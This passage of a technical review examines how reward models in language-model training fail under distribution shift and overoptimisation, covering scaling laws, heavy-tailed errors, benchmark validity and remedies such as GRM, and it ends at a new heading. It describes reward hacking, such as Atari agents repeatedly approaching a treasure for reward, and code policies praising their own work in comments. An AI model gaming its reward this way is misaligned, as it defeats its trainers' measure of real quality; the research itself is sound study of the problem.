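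In one case, the Skywork model correctly ranked a response that challenged a loaded question above one that accepted its premise, in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a cutoff between those scores would have blocked it in English and passed it in Ukrainian. Responses in languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. Zhou and colleagues link this to uncertainty, since the models tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but uncertainty did not account for the whole effect.

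Such shifts are not surprising, since comparisons don't fix a zero point. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy might learn to earn more reward by switching languages. But they translated prompts and responses together, so their experiment doesn't show how a Ukrainian response to an English prompt would score.

Translation quality can distort such tests in either direction. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that one model that judges answers about images fell from 68.8% to 58.1% accuracy when a weaker system did the translating. Part of the drop that LeVine and colleagues measured may also come from their translation program. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found the opposite risk in models that choose among fixed options. On one reading test, the models averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7% on a language model's translations and 94.1% on human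 translations. A test set translated by a language model can therefore make a drop look smaller than it would be on text that people wrote.

### Why a small change can do more harm than a large one

A reward model can go from Python to American history with little trouble and yet fail because of a comment, but some of this contrast comes from comparing different tests. The Python-trained model scored 84% on history, about 12 points below what the same language model could reach with history examples. The Skywork model lost a similar amount, 16 points, to paraphrasing. Only more hostile changes, such as misleading comments, did far more damage.

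Those changes all break the link between quality and a feature that the reward model uses in its place. A new topic usually preserves such links, since competent answers about history and code both sound fluent and helpful. On this view, the distance between topics matters less than whether the model's shortcuts still track quality. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Identical comments had no effect, while contradictory ones did severe damage, and the reward models of Clymer and colleagues did worst where the perplexity rule also failed.

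This explanation is incomplete, because look-alike letters don't favour either response. They probably reduce accuracy by breaking familiar words into unusual tokens, which gives the network a poor representation of the text from the start. Accuracy then falls toward 50%, as it did for both models in the table, whereas a misleading cue can push it far below that. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a useful sign that a model has learned a wrong rule rather than just lost information.

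Wu and colleagues also suspect that leading models are overfitted to RewardBench. The results with swapped maths formats partly support this, but overfitting to RewardBench can't explain the failures that Clymer and colleagues found in models trained before the benchmark existed.

### Flaws that accuracy doesn't show

These tests cover only the changes that someone thought to make, and guided search widens that range but does not remove the limit. Average accuracy also hides rare errors. The flaw in the earlier example, which overrates one response in a thousand, would affect only about six of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, which measures average performance, whereas a reward model used for training has to perform well even in the worst case.

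A large drop in accuracy also doesn't mean that a policy would find the flaw. A policy that writes code could easily start adding comments that praise its own work. It would be much less likely to start replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones, because the starting model almost never does so and the KL penalty lowers the reward for such unlikely text. The look-alike letters are therefore probably less dangerous in training than the comments, even though they lowered the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 33 points.

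## Experiments that optimise against a reward model

Researchers can only find out which flaws a policy will exploit by optimising it against a reward model and measuring true quality as the reward model's score rises. Having people judge enough responses would cost too much, so most of these experiments replace human judgement with a program's score, called the gold reward, and treat it as the truth. Researchers use the gold reward to label pairs of responses, train a reward model (usually a smaller network) on those labels, and optimise a policy against that reward model alone. They then use the gold reward to measure how much of the apparent improvement is real.

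### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In most runs, a program compared clips of play about 1.7 seconds long and picked the one that earned more points, so the game score was an early example of a gold reward. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The program made most of them while the agent was training, so new labels kept covering the agent's new behaviour.

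The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent had a finished reward model from the start, which should have made learning easier, but it didn't do significantly better in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Leike and colleagues later reprinted a plot from this experiment.

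Over stretches of 1,000 steps, the frozen models' rewards generally matched the game's well. They matched less precisely over 25 steps, the length of one clip, and Ibarz and colleagues think the agents exploited this imprecise timing. A label on a whole clip doesn't show when the points arrived, so a model might, for example, give its reward just before the agent picks up a treasure. An agent could then collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the treasure and backing away. When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, exploits like this didn't last, because the program could label clips of them as bad.

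### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of them. The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model. They described the gain in gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

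best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much gold reward each unit of d would add if nothing went wrong, and β measures how quickly the benefit is lost as d grows. This β is not the weight on KL divergence in earlier formulas. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N. The gain in gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at 25 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning declines more gently, and its gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

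Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold reward from the model's size.

The researchers also proposed a cause for each term. Suppose a reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the variance. Each extra point of score then corresponds to 0.8 extra points of gold reward on average, however high the score is. Such noise reduces the gain in gold reward by a fixed proportion, which lowers α, but it can't make the gold reward fall. They attributed the fall, and hence most of β, to out-of-distribution failure. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't examine what the reward models had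 learned.

Other results from these experiments bear on how developers use reward models:

- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. The same number of nats therefore means different things for different methods.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It allowed a higher score from the reward model at a given distance, but no more gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.
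- A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times didn't help, while four times as much data helped substantially.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

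### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to any given prompt with probability p, so a larger p means more overlap between the candidates for different prompts. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is μ. Whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards or the future prompts.

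The proof bounds the gain in terms of K and M separately.

**The KL budget.** A standard inequality says that, for any function f,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the starting policy).

Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the rewards are normally distributed, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Substituting this and dividing by t gives

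gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Suppose, generously, that the policy knows the exact gold reward of every compared response and picks the best candidate for the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which that candidate's reward exceeds μ, or 0 if no candidate is above average.

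Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the compared candidates, where R is a candidate's reward. There are at most 2pM such candidates on average, and each contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average. The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is no more than the logarithm of that quantity, so

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

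This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and minimising it in the same way gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the bound. Neither depends on how the reward model is trained, and both hold for noisy labels.

With p = 0.01, the data limit works out as follows:

| Comparisons (M) | Largest possible gain | KL budget at which data become the limit |
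| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 2.3σ | 2.6 nats |
| 30,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats |
| 30,000,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 nats |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, doesn't even double the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to the upper bound. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to get a full ranking. The policy then picks the best of a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. As K and p√M grow, its gain approaches at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound. At p = 0.01, this guarantee requires at least 80,000 comparisons, so the figure for M = 600 is only an upper bound.

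The bound levels off but never falls, so it doesn't by itself explain overoptimisation. In the theory, the best possible reward model scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels. A policy's average score then equals its average gold reward, so a larger KL budget can't lower it. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in gold reward, so their reward models' scores were not the best estimates the data allowed.

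### Testing the data limit

In the test of this law, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The learners were explicit reward models built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and the researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then used each learner to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

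For each learner, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Across the ten settings, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward (R²). Four of the settings show how it compared with other curves:

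| Learner | Labels | Method | R² for √log M | R² for log M | R² for √M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They hardly separate √log M from log M, because once a and b are free, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range of M. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better for the smallest learner. With exact labels, paired tests favoured √log M for the two larger learners, but not for the smallest. The choice matters for extrapolation, because with 10,000 times more data than the largest set, √log M predicts a further gain of about 1.1 times the rise already seen, and log M predicts about 1.5 times.

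Also, because a and b are fitted freely, the test checks the shape of the law but not the size of the gain, and nobody measured p. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the results don't show how much additional labels on the same prompts would help.

A deeper mismatch is that labels in the theory carry no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas the test used new prompts with newly written responses. Read literally, the theory allows almost no gain on these. The learners did well because they had generalised from some responses to others, and the assumption of independent rewards leaves out the structure that makes this possible. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, so p stands in for generalisation, which the theory doesn't explain. The law may well be a good empirical summary,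 but its fit is weak evidence that the proof identifies the cause.

The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions had longer lower tails than upper ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The first half of the proof relies on extreme rewards being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the reward model's errors don't have this property. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and light-tailed otherwise. The paper proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, for any average score, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

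Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. A policy that behaves like the starting policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes responses with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that departs from the starting policy only once in 100,000 attempts, to write a response with an error above 1,000,000, also gains about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

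The true quality of such a policy is about the same as before, because nearly all its responses are unchanged. A KL penalty doesn't rule out the policy, because the penalty on it is almost zero. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence.

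Penalising the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead can close this loophole. This divergence is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio, so it penalises large ratios much more heavily. It is 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two policies above, and it rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) added heavy-tailed noise to the scores of a small reward model and used a higher-order Rényi penalty. Gold reward kept rising with the score over the whole range tested.

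### Which errors real reward models make

Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed scores, because a limit on input length means there are finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

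They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also points out that they didn't fit a standard tail distribution or check whether its parameters were stable.

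Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. Without independence, light tails do not guarantee any improvement. In their example, true quality has a standard normal distribution, and errors are normal with variance 4 for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting more strongly on the score eventually gains no true quality. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this general kind explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

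Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the corresponding results for best-of-N when true quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the score | Average true quality as N grows |
| --- | --- |
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Eventually returns to the starting average |
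| Normal, but largest for bad responses | Can fall below the starting average |

They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using a public set of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on code. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy at any N above 1. By N = 32, it had fallen by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with a Starling 7B model and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

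The Starling model is probably the one whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to look light-tailed. Even heavy-tailed errors, if independent of quality, would only bring accuracy back to its starting level, while these models took it well below. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that errors depend on quality, at least for some models on code, and that the shape of the tail matters less. Consistent with this, the spread of the highest scores did not help predict where limiting N would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as Gui and colleagues' measure, which is based on the correctness of the top-scoring responses. Ranking accuracy is a better warning sign than one might expect from the argument about rare flaws, at least for N up to 32.

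Rarer flaws could still appear at larger N. The flaw described earlier, which affects one response in a thousand, would change only about 3% of choices at N = 32. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can guarantee that improvement continues once N exceeds the size of the set.

### When the gold reward is also a model

The Atari game score was the true measure of success in the game, and correctness is close to that for coding problems. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues instead used neural networks as gold reward models, which can also be wrong about the unusual responses that optimisation produces. If the gold model and the learned reward model both overrate long answers, the gold reward will keep rising as answers get longer, even though people wouldn't see an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models from different pretraining runs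 share some errors, so these curves probably understate the harm from overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judgement.

They also warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the GPT-3-era models in their experiments could not do. Aouad and colleagues used much newer models, but only selected among responses that a fixed 4-billion-parameter model had already written. They did not study human preferences or policies that change during training, and left both for future work.

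## Evidence from full training runs

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, the distribution shift is a side effect of the prompts they choose and what the policy learns to write. They usually evaluate the trained model on tests that weren't used in the reward, such as maths competitions, coding problems and chat questions graded by another language model. Full training runs can therefore show whether a reward model's errors matter in practice, which gold-reward experiments can only suggest. Full runs provide weaker evidence about why the errors matter, because two runs with different reward models often differ in other ways too, and the true reward is unavailable for comparison.

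### A benchmark that predicts selection but not training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In most areas, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

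The researchers then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests. The average result correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice among 16 mattered little. The benchmark may therefore be less useful for predicting how well reward models select responses from today's models.

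They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used for the last column.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
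| Other lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selection, yet they barely improved the policy in training. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained Llama base with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards, so the gap appeared even between closely related models. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share Tulu's tokeniser, so none came from a separate model family.

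Among the nine well-matched reward models, the published benchmark scores have a correlation of about 0.72 with selection results and about −0.26 with training results. Nine runs are too few to distinguish the training correlation from zero. The benchmark could identify terrible reward models, but a reward model scoring 50 produced as good a policy as one scoring 69. The training results also look somewhat better than they should, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run and would not show a later decline from overoptimisation.

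### Why training is harder to predict

Best-of-16 sampling moves only about 1.8 nats from the starting model by the usual formula, but training can move the policy much further from anything in the benchmark.

Even at the start of training, a benchmark can mislead if its responses come from other models rather than the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models with different proportions of response pairs from the policy. The one trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A benchmark of other models' responses would therefore have favoured the reward model that was less accurate on this policy's responses.

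A benchmark closer to the intended use can better predict the results of training with a reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a Tulu policy. Scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench.

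Reward models with similar benchmark scores can still produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which did about equally well on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. It may have helped that Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell.

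### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's responses to a prompt.

To see why it matters, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response y. If V is the policy's average score, the gradient of V with respect to the logit of y is π(y)[r(y) − V]. Since π(y) is at most 1,

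squared length of the gradient = Σ π(y)²[r(y) − V]² ≤ Σ π(y)[r(y) − V]² = reward variance.

If a reward model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes, even when the scores rank the responses perfectly. For real language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

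They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model as the gold reward. They made a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11 by shrinking the gaps in the gold reward without changing the order. The five learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

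How far this carries over depends on the training algorithm. Many developers now use GRPO, which draws several responses to a prompt and usually divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. Shrinking every gap between scores by the same factor would then make no difference, but the division also amplifies noise when the real gaps are small. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, reports signs of this in a search agent trained with a noisy language-model judge. Over the course of training, the agent scored between 55.8% and 64.8% on held-out questions without the division, and between 49.7% and 58.7% with it.

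A reward model's errors can also help the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rate at which a response's logit grows in a simple policy like the one above, π(y)[r(y) − V], where V is the average reward. Suppose an excellent response worth 1 has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.5 has a probability of 30%, and the rest are worth 0. V is then 0.16, so the mediocre response's logit grows about 12 times as fast as the excellent one's. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0, only the excellent response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre responses can stall training for arbitrarily long, so an error like this can speed up progress.

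They also prove that errors on responses that are improbable at the start have little effect, but this guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With errors of size 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the policy is guaranteed to stay within 5% of the correctly trained one for one unit of training time only if the misjudged responses have a starting probability below about 5 in a million. For two units, the limit is about 2 in 10 billion. A rare flaw may therefore be harmless in a short run and still matter in a long one, so this result need not contradict the earlier argument about rare flaws.

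Shang and colleagues used this theory to design accuracy measures that give harmful mistakes more weight. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Unfamiliar prompts and larger reward models

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of prompt shift in a large training project. The team trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model for the RLHF stage. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. The team therefore took its prompts from that training data and left out maths and competitive programming. In early experiments that kept the maths prompts, performance on AIME25 dropped by 2%, which is less than one of its 30 competition problems. The collapses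 are the more serious finding, but the team only reports noticing them during development and gives no controlled comparison.

The evidence on reward model size is better. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The smallest scored 92.0% on RewardBench and the largest 95.2%, a small gap given how differently the training runs went. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its chat score depended heavily on whether the grading adjusted for length and style. With the largest, response length stayed much more stable, and AIME25 accuracy ended about 3% higher.

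Runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model also broke down sooner. The first version lasted about 350 steps. Averaging the loss differently and squashing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 extended this to 950. With the largest reward model, training was stable without these changes or a KL penalty. But that run trained a different policy, so the size of the reward model may not be the only reason it was stable.

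Even the largest reward model was unreliable on requests with exact constraints. RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter model's chat score from 70.0 to 90.1, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey such constraints, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model giving high scores to qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. A later stage, in which a program checked the constraints, raised the IFEval score to 90.4.

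When the policy ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, the reward model scored the unfinished text. Its training had included no such text and did not guarantee a low score, but it usually gave one, which discouraged the policy from rambling.

### Better maths from a chat reward

The same RLHF stage used no code prompts, but it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 56.7 to 67.2. Wang and colleagues think the main cause was that responses became shorter and less repetitive.

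Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied such gains under more controlled conditions. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, they kept the algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed and varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was never given the correct answer.

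| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a learned reward improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a checker, except on the hardest problems. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain did not come only from better formatting. Initially, only 1.8% of answers were correct but in the wrong format. The advantage in chat remained with a second judge and when the grading discounted length and style.

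These results are good evidence that a learned reward need not damage abilities outside its own domain, but weaker evidence that the reward model can judge maths. Very different rewards led to nearly the same maths scores, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for much of the gain, so training may mostly have brought out abilities that the base model already had. None of the eight main runs used a random reward, which would have helped separate these explanations.

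The result also seems to conflict with Nvidia's decision to leave out maths prompts, possibly because the policies started at different levels. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on AIME25 before RLHF, while Yin and colleagues' model began at 7.7% on a similar test. A reward model might rank a weak policy's answers correctly and still give misleading rewards to a strong policy. The runs also differed in their reward models and in length, with Yin and colleagues training for only 60 rounds.

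Their results are also evidence against a general rule that the reward model and policy must share a lineage. The main reward model was built on Llama, yet it greatly improved a Qwen policy. A smaller reward model built on Qwen did about as well on maths and Arena-Hard, but worse on another chat test (53.5 against 61.2). The effect Malik and colleagues found may be specific to their reward models, or it may matter more when the policy has already had some instruction training.

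### Length penalties in 2026

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of their eight training stages, so that the policy would spend less time optimising a reward that it could exploit. Nvidia had put it straight after supervised training, because the shorter responses helped the later stages. The Amazon team used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, and it too had trouble with prompts:

- Training on an unfiltered set of simple conversations, HH-RLHF, noticeably harmed coding and instruction following.
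- On HelpSteer3, a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- The reward model could not reliably judge prompts with complex constraints or prompts for agents.

The team settled on a filtered version of HH-RLHF. The final run raised the win rate on hard chat prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

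Responses had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the team added a length penalty. The penalty lowers an overlong response's score in proportion to its excess length, but only if the reward model gave it a positive score. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.2 on this reward model, and the rejected ones −8.4. A policy response with a similar score would not be penalised, however long it was.

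## What the remedies reveal about the causes

A length penalty corrects one known fault without addressing its cause. Other remedies are based on a theory of why reward models fail, so trying them also tests the theory. For example, if a reward model improves when training protects its pretrained features, damage to those features was probably part of the problem. This inference can be wrong, because a remedy may work for a reason its designers didn't have in mind.

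### Protecting pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can distort the pretrained features of image networks. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a remedy for reward models, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new reward layer. Both layers use the same hidden representation, and training minimises

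loss = (1 − α) · L_preference + α · L_text.

L_preference is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the most reliable version, L_text is −log σ(β log π(y|x)) for the preferred response y, so it falls as the model gives that response a higher probability. The default α is only 0.01, but the text loss still discourages changes that would make the hidden representation useless for generating text.

The researchers trained models based on Gemma 2B with different amounts of data, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on two other datasets. For the frozen models, they kept the language model fixed and trained only a new scoring head.

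| Training pairs | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
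| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Comparing frozen and fine-tuned models tests feature distortion directly. With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning helped on familiar data and hurt on HHH-Alignment, as the theory predicts, but it made no difference on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning was better everywhere. Distortion therefore seems to outweigh the benefits of fine-tuning only when data are scarce.

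GRM's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on HHH-Alignment was 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points, so it barely depended on the amount of data. Fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs may still distort some features while improving others by more. Or the text loss may help in another way, since it also trains the model to write the responses people preferred. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a different idea, a penalty added to the preference loss. The penalty equals the highest KL-penalised reward any policy could get from the reward model. Under certain assumptions, it becomes a loss that raises the optimal policy's probability of generating preferred responses. GRM then replaces that policy with a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it resists optimisation.

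GRM resisted optimisation better in practice than ordinary reward models. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-405 sampling raised the gold reward by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the ordinary model. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold reward started to fall early with the ordinary models but kept rising with GRM.

Later results are mixed. An 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and data. But GRM-Llama3-8B, from the same line of models, did very badly when Wu and colleagues encoded the prompts. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward-model design, argues more generally that methods for improving a single model can leave its systematic biases in place.

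### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

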